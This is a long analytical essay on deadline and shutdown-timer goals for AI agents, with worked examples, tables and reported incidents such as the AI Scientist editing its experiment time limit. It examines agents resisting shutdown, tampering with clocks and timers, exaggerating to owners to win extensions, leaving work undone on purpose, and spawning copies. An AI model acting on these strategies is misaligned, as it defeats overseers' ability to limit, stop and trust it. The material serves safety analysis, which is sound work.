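Arbital also proposes making the agent satisfice instead of maximise. A satisficing broomstick accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. It can find a plan that is reasonably sure to fill the cauldron, carry it out and do no more, without acting on remote possibilities about cameras or clocks. Arbital acknowledges that flooding the workshop would also pass the test, and that the rule does not forbid damage after 1 pm. Satisficing removes the pressure to continue but gives the agent no reason to stop. Because it makes many plans equally acceptable, a rule that breaks ties by least energy would affect which plan the agent chooses.

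### The shutdown timer

A designer can also make being off part of the goal. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which is the usual reason for expecting an agent to resist shutdown. But an agent that has to fetch coffee today loses nothing by being off tomorrow. The shutdown timer, an idea from online discussions of AI alignment, builds on this by giving the agent the goal of being off after the deadline.

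The designer can make rewards depend on the date by giving each step its own reward rule, so that what earns reward at step 3 may earn nothing at step 11. Such a goal is time-consistent for the same reason as one with a fixed deadline. The designer can also join two such goals in sequence, with one applying up to step T and the other from step T + 1. The agent then maximises the sum of both.

In a shutdown timer, the earlier goal is the task. Its reward at each step lies between a lowest value L and a highest value U. The later goal need last only one step. It gives 0 if the agent is off at that step, and otherwise a penalty of

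C·T·(U − L).

T·(U − L) is the largest difference that any choice could make to the agent's total reward for the task. The designer picks a number C greater than 1, and the penalty is C times that difference.

If some policy is certain to have the agent off by step T + 1, then under the best policy the agent is off with a probability of at least 1 − 1/C. To prove this, suppose the best policy gave a smaller probability, s. The agent could earn at most T·U from the task. Its expected penalty would be (1 − s)·C·T·(U − L), and since 1 − s is greater than 1/C, this is more than T·(U − L). Its total would therefore be less than

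T·U − T·(U − L) = T·L.

The policy that is certain to shut the agent down incurs no penalty and earns at least T·L, because every step of the task gives at least L. It therefore beats the supposedly best policy, which is a contradiction.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the agent has to give up task reward to be off on time. If shutting down is easy and loses the agent no reward, the best policy does it with certainty, whatever the value of C.

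The timer, like any deadline in the goal, still gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off before T. Suppose a robot has ten minutes to fold laundry and could make itself secure in two. Securing itself would take 20% of its time, so doing so is worthwhile if the robot estimates more than a 20% chance that someone will otherwise switch it off before it has folded anything. Taking over the world would gain it nothing if that took at least a day. The timer's proposer accepts that it is hardly a form of corrigibility, since it doesn't depend on anyone's decision. The proposer also claims that the agent would not want to corrupt its own clock, which the next section examines.

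The task's rewards should also be positive. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) treats an agent's death as a state with permanently zero reward, and concludes that the agent's drive for self-preservation depends on the range of its rewards. If a task's rewards run from −1 to 0 and being off counts as 0, an agent with a shutdown timer can do no better than to switch itself off at once, so the theorem still holds but the task doesn't get done.

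### How large to make the penalty

A larger C gives a stronger guarantee, but it also makes the agent care more about tiny changes in the chance of shutdown. The table gives the figures for a task of ten steps with a reward range of 1.

| C | Penalty for being on | Guaranteed chance of being off | Value to the agent of raising that chance by 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 0.002 |
| 10 | 100 | 90% | 0.01 |
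| 100 | 1,000 | 99% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 99.99% | 10 |

At C = 1,000, the agent would give up a full step's reward to raise the chance of shutdown by one in 10,000. At C = 10,000, it would give up the entire task for the same increase. These numbers matter because, by Cromwell's rule, shutdown is never certain. The off switch might fail, or someone might turn the agent back on. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that a guaranteed shutdown is always available.

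A small failure rate weakens the guarantee only slightly. If the most reliable policy leaves the agent on with probability ε, the same proof gives a chance of being off of at least 1 − 1/C − ε. At C = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 99.89% instead of 99.9%.

The agent's incentives are the harder problem. It may have reason to guard against its own survival, for example by building a second system to outlast it and switch it off if the shutdown fails. Conitzer raises the same worry about any AI whose goal is to be off. Such an AI might create other powerful systems to make sure the shutdown has worked, or make major changes in the world to favour its plan.

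The timer's proposer replies that the agent won't find a successor worth building if the designer keeps C small enough that the demanded reliability, 1 − 1/C, stays below the achievable reliability, 1 − ε. This condition is too weak because it allows any C up to 1/ε, where perfect insurance is worth T·(U − L) to the agent, as much as the whole task. To keep the insurance worth less than one step's reward, the designer must keep C below 1/(ε·T). For ten steps and ε = 0.0001, the limit on C is 1,000 rather than 10,000.

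An agent with nothing else to do may build a guard even if the guard has little expected value. Critics of the timer point out that an agent may finish its task with half a day to spare, and that it will then pursue whatever expected utility remains, however small. A small reward for every step it spends off before T would give it a reason to shut down sooner. If the reward is 0.05 per step and the guard is worth 0.1, the agent won't delay its shutdown by more than two steps to build it. Without such a reward, the timer permits the delay that Conitzer wants to avoid, in which an AI could already shut down but spends the interval preparing.

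### Cheaper ways to insure against survival

Goldstein and Robinson, who propose giving an AI no final goal except its own shutdown, are more optimistic. A paperclip maker can keep checking its paperclips after it succeeds, but an agent that has shut down can't do anything more. They also argue that a thinking agent can be certain that it exists, so it could hardly believe by mistake that it had shut down. They consider that an agent might disempower humanity before trying to shut down, if it fears that its attempt will fail and that people will then stop it from trying again. But they expect the agent to find a reasonable attempt at shutdown more reliable, because people might block its attempt to disempower them.

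Their argument about checking covers the period after shutdown, and an agent with a timer has the whole task in which to build a guard. But if the agent can tell that it is still on, it can try again to shut down, which reduces the risk with little loss of reward. Suppose each attempt fails with probability 0.01, independently of the others. In the ten-step task with C = 1,000, starting one step early allows two attempts and cuts the risk from 0.01 to 0.0001. This is worth 99 to the agent, which loses at most 1 in reward. A third attempt would be worth only 0.99, so if the extra lost step would have brought a reward of 1, the agent plans for only two attempts and ends its work slightly early without interfering with the world.

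Repeated attempts don't prevent someone from restarting the agent later. Goldstein and Robinson distinguish a goal of temporary shutdown from a goal of permanent shutdown. They worry that an agent expecting to wake up might set up cyber defences to protect itself while it is off. They think an agent with a goal of permanent shutdown may have less incentive to entrench, but a commenter on an earlier draft objected that it might want to disempower humanity so that nobody could ever revive it. The timer avoids most of this because the penalty applies at a single step. The agent wants to be off at step T + 1 and doesn't care whether anyone restarts it at step T + 2. If a designer extended the later goal to a year as a precaution, the agent would have a reason to prevent a restart throughout that year.

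The designer also has to define "off" carefully. Goldstein and Robinson suggest requiring the agent's computing use to fall below a threshold. They also mention the danger that an agent regards all its copies and similar versions as itself, and tries to destroy the world to be sure they are all gone. A definition that covers only one running program would leave out any successors. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) gives one possible definition of a safe state, in which the agent has shut down without creating any remote subagents, but concedes that their creation may be hard to quantify. If the timer included this condition, building a guard system would count as a failure, but the agent would also have a reason to build one that the test misses.

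Conitzer proposes making the intended exit easy. An AI that escapes a deliberately weak inner sandbox finds an extremely simple, fast and reliable shutdown button. It is still inside an outer sandbox that is as hard to escape as possible. For a shutdown timer, a better button lowers ε, which reduces the value of every other kind of insurance. Improving the button therefore seems better than increasing C, which raises that value.

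### Doubt about the time under a shutdown timer

An agent with a plain deadline keeps working in case its clock is wrong. A shutdown timer largely reverses this. In the ten-step task with C = 1,000, let h be the chance that the penalty step arrives before the agent can next shut down. One more step of work gains at most 1 and has an expected loss of 10,000·h, so the agent continues only if h is below one in 10,000. If it has no information about which of the ten steps it is in, h is about one in ten, the expected loss is 1,000, and it shuts down at once.

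The effect can last beyond the penalty step. An agent that is still on after that step should have no reason to do anything in particular. But if it suspects that its clock runs fast, it again acts as though that were certain and the penalty were still to come. Its best action is then to shut down, unless it thinks it would have several safe steps left. The tiny doubt that keeps the plain deadline agent working now helps the designer, but the agent may abandon its task too soon. A designer who wants the whole task done has to give the agent a reliable clock or choose a smaller C.

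A stranger objection is that, once the deadline has passed, an agent might devote itself entirely to building a time machine so that it could go back and improve its earlier rewards. Even if it thought success very unlikely, nothing else would have any value to it. The timer's proposer replies that improving the past could gain the agent at most T·(U − L), while the penalty for failing to shut down is C times as large. This reply works as long as the agent has not yet incurred the penalty. If the agent is sure that it has, shutting down no longer helps, and undoing the penalty would be worth more than redoing the task.

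The proposer also observes that reinforcement learning algorithms assume that past rewards can't change. Lattimore and Hutter's model makes the same assumption. An agent that reasons this way will never look for a time machine, but it might still find an ordinary way to influence the past if the designer defines the reward loosely. For example, if the goal is for an evening count to show that a thousand paperclips were made by noon, the agent has a reason to act all afternoon.

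These results all concern agents that choose the best policy for the goal as written, but training may produce a different kind of agent. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent whose designers want it to shut down, but which may come to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake. It then has an incentive to stay on so that it can keep taking such steps indefinitely. Conitzer mentions a simpler failure, in which earlier training to complete every objective leads an AI to postpone its shutdown until it has done the secondary task as well as possible.

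### Deadlines at an unknown date

Uncertainty about when the deadline falls also changes what an agent does long before the deadline. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* models an unknown deadline as a mixture of fixed deadlines, each with its own probability. A reward at step t is then weighted by the probability that the deadline has not passed by t. In the waiting problem, stopping at step t brings a reward of t/(t+1). Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any step from 1 to 5. Stopping at step 1 is worth 0.5, stopping at step 2 is worth 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.533, and stopping at step 3 is worth 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45. The agent stops at step 2, although it would wait until step 5 if it knew the deadline fell there.

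If the deadline instead has a 10% chance of falling after each step, it works like the constant risk of death described earlier, so the agent behaves as if γ = 0.9 and stops at step 3. A designer who leaves the deadline open in this way gets a discounted goal in practice, with no date after which outcomes stop counting.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes an agent that is warned of the deadline, and can still meet it by responding immediately, from one that is "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff". In the waiting problem, an agent that expects a warning can wait until it comes and then stop. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any of the five steps, the agent gets 0.71 on average, compared with 0.533 without a warning. An agent that trusts the warning also has much less reason to suspect afterwards that the deadline is still open.

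The study works out how an agent should spend its thinking time in the case with a signal. Suppose three procedures produce decisions of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the deadline is known to be 7 seconds, the agent should run only the best procedure and get 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, running the best procedure alone gives an average of 0.21, because it finishes in time in 30% of cases. Running all three in order of quality gives an average of 0.25, because the agent usually has an answer from an earlier procedure when the deadline arrives.

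### Rolling windows and discounts without a date

An agent whose goal has a rolling horizon, or discounts from the present, never has to work out whether a deadline has passed, because its goal has no fixed end. Doubt about the date can still affect the agent's predictions, such as whether a shop that closes on Sundays will be open, but it doesn't change how much the agent cares about an outcome.

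The answer is different for an agent that discounts from a fixed origin, giving a reward at step t a weight of γ^t. If the agent knows the date, this ranks its options the same way as discounting from the present. If it doesn't know the date, the sizes of the weights matter as well as their ratios. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that no steps or ten steps have passed. At γ = 0.9, a reward now has a weight of 1 in the first case and 0.9^10, or about 0.35, in the second.

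Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that zero or ten steps have passed, and it discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. One action yields a reward of 1 if no steps have passed, another yields 2 if ten have passed, and each yields nothing otherwise. If the agent discounts from the present, it values the actions at 0.5 and 1 and takes the second. If it discounts from the origin, it values them at 0.5 and 0.35 and takes the first, as though it were 74% confident, rather than 50%, that no time had passed.

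A fixed deadline has the same effect in its most extreme form. The agent gives zero weight to the possibilities in which the deadline has passed, so it acts as though they didn't exist. Discounting from the origin only makes the agent favour earlier dates, by a factor that grows with the gap between the dates. With a gap of 100 steps and γ = 0.9, the agent almost completely ignores the later date.

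Designers can easily overlook the choice of origin, since the two forms of discounting are interchangeable for any agent with a working clock. The rolling-horizon agent that rewrites itself has the same weakness. When it freezes its weights, it replaces a goal that needs no date with a fixed deadline, and from then on it has to know how much time has passed. The chain of daily deadlines is less sensitive to errors about the time. An agent that has lost count of the days but knows the hour behaves as it should, because every day has the same weights. If it is unsure whether midnight has passed, it has to consider today's last few minutes and the whole of tomorrow, both at full weight.

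## When an agent gains by altering the clock or the deadline

An agent with a fixed deadline learns the time from a clock or counter, which a capable agent may be able to alter. Whether it gains by doing so depends on how its goal defines time. If the goal depends on the time that has actually passed, and the agent uses the clock only as evidence of it, a false clock merely misinforms the agent. If the goal depends on the clock reading itself, so that a reward has full weight as long as the clock shows T or less, the agent can make later rewards count by changing the reading.

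*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that sees d(r) in place of the real reward r, where d is a feature of the world that the agent's actions can change. If the agent rigs its sensor to always report 1, then d(r) = 1 for every r. The same notation works for a clock, with elapsed time t in place of r. An accurate clock shows d(t) = t, a clock running at half speed shows t/2, and a stopped clock always shows the same number. One kind of fixed-deadline goal counts a reward if t ≤ T, and the other counts it if d(t) ≤ T. The agent may be able to change d, though it can't change t.

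Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. The car gains only because its reward depends on the position the receiver shows. If its goal were to be at the destination, it would gain nothing from the bug.

An agent's incentive to alter its clock also depends on whether its goal counts elapsed time or the clock's reading. In the waiting problem with T = 5, an agent with either goal plans to stop at step 5 for a reward of 5/6. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the clock is one step slow. If the goal counts elapsed time, waiting until the clock shows 5 would make the agent too late 10% of the time, so it stops when the clock shows 4, for an average reward of 0.803. It would give up as much as 0.03 in reward for a reliable clock. An agent whose goal counts the reading would instead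 give up some reward to make the clock a step slow. It could then stop at the true step 6, while the clock still showed 5, and collect 6/7, a gain of 1/42, or about 0.024.

Protecting a clock is usually harmless, but an agent can overdo it. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent that wants better information about its task might seek it in harmful ways, such as forcibly interrogating its user. An agent that wants to know the time might connect to outside servers without permission, or refuse a correction it believes is wrong.

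An agent whose goal measures time by a clock's reading may also need to know the real time, for instance to reach a shop before it closes. Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent has less reason to falsify an observation if it also uses that observation to plan. If the agent has only one clock, stopping it would make the agent late for the shop. If it has two, it can stop the one that sets its deadline and plan by the other. Adding a spare clock for reliability therefore weakens this deterrent, unless the goal also takes the spare into account.

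### The direction of the incentive for each goal

Suppose each goal measures time by clock readings and the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step. The total is 10 whether the goal uses a deadline ten steps away, a ten-step rolling window or a discount factor of γ = 0.9. If the clock runs at half speed, each reading lasts for two steps, so every weight applies to two rewards and the total doubles. If every step brings a loss of 1, the agent gains by making the clock run fast.

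| Goal that counts the reading | How the agent gains from rewards | Total with rewards of 1, clock at half speed | How the agent avoids losses | Total with losses of 1, clock at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline, 10 steps left | Slow, stop or set back the clock, which keeps the deadline open | 20 | Speed up the clock or set it past T, which closes the deadline early | −5 |
| Rolling horizon, H = 10 | Slow or stop the clock, which keeps more of the future inside the window | 20 | Speed up the clock, which pushes losses out of the window | −5 |
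| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Slow or stop the clock, which reduces discounting | 20 | Speed up the clock, which increases discounting | −5.3 |

If the same goals counted elapsed time, the totals would stay at 10 and −10 whatever the clock showed.

An agent that can move the clock both ways can choose which steps count. For example, a job might give a reward of -1 per step for five steps and then +1 per step for five more. Under a ten-step deadline, the total reward is 0. If the agent sets the clock past the deadline T for the first five steps and back to before T for the last five, only the positive rewards count and the total is 5.

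An agent with a discounted goal can increase the weight of a future reward by setting the clock back. Suppose the weight is γ raised to the clock reading when the reward arrives minus the reading now. If γ is 0.9, a reward that arrives when the clock shows 22 less than it does now has a weight of 0.9^(−22), or about 10. The further back the agent sets the clock, the larger the weight. A designer can remove this gain by capping the weight at 1, but the agent would still gain by stopping the clock.

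A stopped clock would also end a rolling-horizon agent's disagreements with its later selves. The window would never move, so every future step would have a weight of 1 whenever the agent decides. The agent would have changed its time weights without editing its goal, so a ban on self-modification that covers only its code would not prevent this. But the goal would no longer be bounded. In the waiting problem, an agent that can stop the clock without losing reward has no best time to collect, just like an agent with no time limit.

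### The price of an extension

In the waiting problem, an agent with deadline T that gets n extra steps can raise its reward from T/(T+1) to (T+n)/(T+n+1). The gain is

n / ((T+1)(T+n+1)).

With T = 5 and n = 1, the gain is 1/42. It approaches 1/6 as n grows, because the agent can't earn more than 1 no matter when it stops. If the agent instead earns 0.5 at every step until the deadline, each extra step adds 0.5, so the gain has no upper limit.

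| Extra steps after T = 5 | Gain in the waiting problem | Gain at 0.5 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.128 | 10 |
| No limit | 0.167 | No limit |

A later deadline also makes an extra step less valuable in the waiting problem. At T = 100, one more step is worth about 0.0001. With a reward of 0.5 per step, an extra step is worth 0.5 regardless of the deadline.

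These figures determine how reliably an inspector must catch tampering with the clock. Suppose the inspector catches it with probability q, and a caught agent loses its whole reward. In the waiting problem, q = 1/36 is enough to deter an agent from taking one extra step, and q = 1/6 deters an extension of any length. An agent that earns 0.5 per step expects 2.5 by the deadline and 12.5 with twenty extra steps, so to deter this extension the inspector would have to catch it at least 80% of the time. Time limits on steady, open-ended work therefore need much more protection than time limits on a single job with a capped reward.

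Tampering can also make other plans worthwhile. The scheme described earlier brings 0.3 per step during twenty steps of preparation and 1 per step afterwards, while honest work brings 0.5 per step. Under a 20-step deadline, the agent works honestly and gets 10. With the clock at half speed, it has 40 steps, so honest work brings 20 and the scheme brings 26. The agent would give up as much as 16 to slow the clock, and would then start the scheme that the deadline was meant to deter.

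When rewards are discounted by elapsed time, a smaller penalty is enough to deter an agent from extending its deadline. With γ = 0.9 and a deadline at step 20, an agent earning 0.5 per step would give up at most 0.61 in reward at step 1 for the right to continue forever. By step 20 it would give up as much as 4.5, so the incentive to extend is greatest near the deadline. This holds only if the discount and the deadline do not depend on the same alterable clock reading, because stopping that clock would remove both.

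### Whether a shutdown timer protects its own clock

The proposer of the shutdown timer claims that an optimal agent would not want to corrupt its own clock, because doing so would lead it to incur the penalty. In the ten-step task with C = 1,000, the penalty for being on at step 11 is 10,000. If the agent makes its clock one step slow, it will still be on at the true step 11. It then loses 10,000 and gains nothing from the task, whose rewards stopped at step 10, so the claim is right in this case.

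The argument assumes that the agent judges the change by its present goal. A hedonistic agent, like the chess player described earlier, could remove the penalty from its goal without altering the clock.

It also assumes that the agent will keep relying on the corrupted clock. If the agent has an accurate clock of its own, it can alter the one on the wall without missing its shutdown. The timer alone leaves it indifferent to doing so. But if a technician planned to switch the agent off when the wall clock showed noon, and the task still had time to run, the agent would gain by setting the wall clock back.

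Above all, the penalty has to depend on elapsed time. The task rewards and the penalty can each depend on either elapsed time or the clock reading, which gives four cases.

| Task rewards follow | Penalty follows | What the agent gains by altering the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Elapsed time | Nothing, and it risks the penalty |
| Elapsed time | Reading | It no longer needs to shut down, but earns no more from the task |
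| Reading | Elapsed time | It can shut down for the penalty step, have itself restarted, and go on earning |
| Reading | Reading | It can stop the clock before the penalty and go on earning for as long as the clock stays stopped |

The second case matters if shutdown is unreliable. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, the agent expects to lose 1 to the penalty even if it does everything right, so it would accept a loss of up to 1 to keep the clock from ever showing 11. In the third case, a one-step penalty is too short, but a longer one would make the agent resist a restart, as described earlier.

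When everything in the objective depends on the clock's reading, the proof that the agent shuts down no longer applies, because it assumes the task lasts at most T steps. A larger penalty does not help if it is never applied, and it also makes the agent guard the altered clock. If somebody might repair the clock and make it jump to 11, triggering the penalty, a 1% chance of that lowers the agent's expected reward by 100, so it would give up a hundred steps' reward to keep people away.

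The forum question *Assuming we have control over the utility function* asks why a designer can't just tell an AI to make paperclips for a set time and then shut down. It suggests that the remaining problem would be finding ways to measure time that the AI cannot hack. But if the goal depends on the actual time elapsed, the AI gains nothing by hacking the measurement. A secure clock is essential only if the goal depends on the clock's reading, or if someone else uses the clock to control the AI.

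### Limits and scores that depend on someone else's clock

Suppose the designer leaves the goal without a deadline and has a scheduling program switch the agent off when the system clock shows T. Even if the goal counts elapsed time perfectly, the agent still gains by altering that clock, because the clock now triggers the shutdown. An agent that earns a reward of 0.5 per step and discounts at γ = 0.99 would give up about 50 units of reward at the last step to keep running forever. If the agent had another source of the time, it could alter the clock without losing track of the time itself.

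Writing a deadline into the goal as well removes this incentive if that deadline falls no later than the outside limit. If it falls ten steps after the limit, the agent earning 0.5 per step would give up as much as 5 in reward to delay the shutdown (ignoring the discount). The designer should therefore treat the outside limit as a backup and set it no earlier than the deadline in the goal.

A sensor other than a clock can also determine when a task ends. *MONA* (2025) describes a small simulated world in which an agent receives +1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera watches the hole, and the episode ends as soon as it sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to push in one box. But the agent can first push a box in front of the camera, which prolongs the episode as stopping the clock would under a deadline, and then push every box into the hole. Each step subtracts 0.01 from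 the reward, so one additional box would make up for up to a hundred additional steps, twice the longest episode allowed.

MONA's remedy is to have the agent optimise one step at a time for the approval of an overseer that looks further ahead. For the box world, the researchers derive this approval from the best policy for an "ideal" reward, which gives +1 for the first box and −1 for each later one. An agent that optimises only the current step gains nothing from blocking the camera, because the extra boxes come later. It might still block the camera if the overseer mistook this for useful work.

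An overseer may also use a timer to score work. Suppose a test gives a program ten points minus one for each second it runs. A program that takes eight seconds earns two points. If the agent that wrote it changes the timer to show one second, the program earns nine. This agent wants the timer to run slow, while an agent paid by the hour would want it to run fast. In both cases, the agent's own knowledge of the time doesn't affect its reward, which depends on the time the overseer sees.

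### Asking, persuading, editing and working faster

An agent can get more time without altering a clock, most innocently by asking for it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a statement of how the company wants its models to behave, requires an agreed "scope of autonomy" for tasks in which the assistant acts on its own. Every scope must include a "shutdown timer", after which the assistant stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. The timer limits how long the assistant may act, but adds no penalty to its goal. In one example, an assistant about to book a business trip proposes to make all the reservations within 24 hours and asks the user to confirm. If the assistant can't finish a task within its scope, it should say so and seek approval for a wider one.

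Whether an agent would want to ask for more time depends on how its goal describes the deadline. If the goal counts only rewards up to step 5, the agent gains nothing from permission to continue until step 6. It would hand in an unfinished job without asking, even if its owner would gladly have waited. If the goal counts rewards up to whatever deadline the owner currently sets, one extra step in the waiting problem is again worth 1/42. That gain gives the agent a reason both to ask for the extension and to manipulate the owner's answer.

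Suppose an honest request succeeds half the time and an exaggerated one succeeds 90% of the time. The honest request is worth about 0.012 to the agent and the exaggerated one about 0.021, so the agent will exaggerate unless it expects to lose more than about 0.01 by doing so. If each extra step were worth 0.5, the agent would gain 0.2 by exaggerating to get one step and 4 by exaggerating to get twenty. When extensions are short and the reward is capped, an owner can therefore deter exaggeration by checking only a few claims about unfinished work.

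The agent can also leave work undone so that its honest request for more time looks convincing. If it earns a reward of 0.5 per step for as long as a job lasts, and the owner grants ten more steps whenever the job is incomplete, then the agent forgoes a reward of 5 by finishing on time. Rewarding the agent for the finished job instead removes this incentive, though the agent may still benefit from an extension if more time makes the result better.

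Editing the stored deadline T changes only the goal of the agent's later self, whereas stopping a clock changes what the agent's present goal counts. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) proposes agents that, like the realistic agent described earlier, score every plan with their current reward function, which includes the stored value of T. In the waiting problem, an agent whose current T is 5 gives no weight to a reward at step 6. If it changed T to 6, its later self would wait until step 6, and the agent would lose the entire 5/6 by its present goal.

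This protection depends on how the agent scores the future. Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* compares three agents that may have different goals at different times. The first judges everything by its present goal, the second judges each moment by the goal it has at that moment, and the third judges everything by its final goal. Suppose each earns 0.5 per step and can change its deadline from 5 to 10. The first gains nothing from the change. The second gains 2.5 if it makes the change before step 6. The third can work until step 10 and change the deadline only then, which would still make steps 6 to 10 count.

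Everitt and colleagues add that an agent using its current reward function may still want to edit it if the stored function affects the world directly. A stored deadline could easily do so. If a server stays on until the date in the agent's settings file, setting a later date keeps the server running. An agent that would lose its last few steps to an early shutdown would then have a reason to edit the file, whether or not it favored the new deadline as a goal. The safest arrangement is to store the agent's goal separately from the schedule for its hardware. According to Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime*, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI made this kind of edit during testing, rewriting its own code to get more time.

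Finally, an agent can do more before the same deadline. If it runs a second copy of itself for ten steps, it can do twenty steps' work and earn 10 instead of 5. It gains as much as it would from ten extra steps without altering the clock or the deadline, so a goal that counts elapsed time gives no protection. With enough copies, it might also prepare the earlier scheme in five steps instead of twenty. The scheme would then overtake honest work after seven steps, well before a 20-step deadline.

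In the waiting problem, an agent gains nothing from extra copies of itself because the reward depends only on the date. Most useful work is more like the steady job, where extra copies do help. OpenAI handles this separately from time. It forbids an assistant to acquire resources or start sub-agents without authorisation, and requires sub-agents to stay within the same scope. A time limit needs rules like these because it restricts how much work an agent does only if something else restricts the agent's speed.

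### Training a system to care about elapsed time

The safest of these goals counts elapsed time, but developers can reward a system in training only according to what their instruments show. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised agent that learns its goal from observations, and find that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

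A deadline has the same ambiguity. Suppose a system earns rewards in training only until noon. It may learn that rewards count until noon, or that they count until the clock shows noon. As long as the clock is right, both goals fit every episode.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a common method in which developers collect people's choices between pairs of event records, each up to some maximum length, and fit a reward function to them. If no record contains a broken clock, developers can't tell from these choices which goal people had in mind. In the paper's model, the fitted reward also contains no information about the agent's environment beyond what the designer's preferences reveal, so it will not account for a clock that the agent can alter.

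Developers could deliberately set the clock wrong in some episodes and use a second, hidden clock to decide when the rewards end. A system that followed the visible clock would then lose reward, so training would teach it not to rely on that clock. It might learn to estimate elapsed time from many sources, which is what the developers want. It might also learn an objective that depends on whatever the hidden clock shows. A third clock would have the same problem, because some instrument always has to decide the reward. With many different clocks, each wrong in some episodes, elapsed time becomes the simpler explanation of the rewards, and one might hope that training favours it. Cohen and colleagues show only that the data can't rule out the other explanation.

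Even slight doubt about which goal is right can lead an agent to tamper with the clock. Suppose an agent earning 0.5 per step assigns a 1% chance that the clock reading, not elapsed time, is what counts. Just before the deadline, it could set the clock back by twenty steps. If the reading counts, the agent earns 10 more, so the expected gain is 0.1. If elapsed time counts, it loses nothing, because work after the deadline has no value. It therefore tampers unless doing so reduces its expected reward by more than 0.1. In the waiting problem, the same agent would have to give up a certain 5/6 at step 5 to collect 6/7 at step 6, and would do so only if it were more than 97% sure that the reading counts.

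Everitt and colleagues discuss two ways to keep falsified observations from distorting an agent's reward. The reward could depend on the agent's whole history and stop once the agent has interfered with the clock. Or it could depend on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that stops a clock knows it has done so, and its estimate of the elapsed time keeps rising. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, and further training may change how the agent represents them. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a belief that one model represents as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A deadline that depended on such a representation could come at the wrong time after an update.

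*Can time preferences make AI safe?* proposes taking the time from local hardware that relies on an unalterable physical process, perhaps radioactive decay. The agent could not slow the decay, but it might still alter the detector or the signal that carries the count to its goal. Using such a process makes tampering harder but does not change what the agent would gain from it.

### How clock tampering differs from reward tampering

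An agent that controls its reward signal can get the maximum reward at every step without doing its task. Hibbard discusses such an argument by Ring and Orseau, who imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. They argue that a reinforcement-learning agent would use the box because it would get a constant reward of 1 inside and less than 1 on average outside. They reach the same conclusion for agents that seek a particular goal or try to predict their observations, but not for agents that seek knowledge. Hibbard notes that the arguments are not complete proofs.

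An agent that stops its clock must still work to earn reward, and the false clock only makes its later work count. An owner may therefore notice reward tampering sooner, because an agent that tampers with its reward stops working, while one that has stopped its clock may just look hardworking.

An agent that can alter both its reward signal and its clock gains more than it would from altering either alone. With ten steps left and a reward of 0.5 per step, it expects a total of 5. Raising the reward signal to 1 per step doubles the total to 10, as does halving the speed of the clock. Doing both raises it to 20. If the deadline depends on actual elapsed time, an agent that controls its reward signal can get no more than 10, so such a deadline limits the value of other kinds of tampering.

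Clock tampering is also easier to check for than reward tampering. An inspector can compare the agent's clock with many clocks the agent does not control, and a large difference shows that something is wrong. For many tasks, nobody has a similar independent measure of the reward the agent should have received.

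## What AI systems have done to timers and time limits

AI systems have extended time limits, made timers show less time than had passed, and moved work to where a timer did not measure it. In all the cases below, someone else used the timer to stop the system's work or to score it, so the cases resemble the scheduling program and the timed test from the previous section more than an agent whose own goal ends at a deadline. Most are reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how it is measured instead of doing the task.

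### The AI Scientist's time limit

The best-known case is the edit by Sakana AI's system, mentioned earlier. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes how the system used language models to propose machine learning ideas, write and run code to test them, and write papers on the results. The researchers limited how long each experiment could run. "In some cases", when an experiment exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

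*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, adds the AI Scientist researchers' own recollections. The system changed its two-hour limit to four hours. In another run, it added a command that relaunched its own script, which then kept calling itself until it crashed. This account is fuller than the original but not independent of it, because Cong Lu and Jeff Clune worked on both the collection and the AI Scientist.

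A commenter on *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, a post about the system, compared the researchers' screenshot with their released code. The time limit in the screenshot appears to be in the experiment file, which the system had been asked to edit, and not in the separate program that runs the experiments. The commenter found no instruction in the released prompts or code to leave the limit alone. On this reading, the system changed one of many settings in a file it was supposed to edit. However, the screenshot seems to come from an earlier version of the code, which the commenter concedes may have contained such an instruction.

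The objection weakens the claim that the system broke out of confinement. The system's developers also described that confinement differently in their two accounts, as "minimal direct sandboxing" in the 2024 paper and as a controlled sandbox in the later collection.

But the incentive to extend the limit does not depend on where the limit was stored. A longer limit made the experiment more likely to finish, and the system may have had no information that the limit was there to save the researchers' computing time. Another commenter compares the system to a junior engineer who raises a timeout to make a failing test pass. If that comparison is right, the system misunderstood its task, and a clear instruction might have prevented the edit. The later cases are harder to explain this way.

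### Timers that score speed

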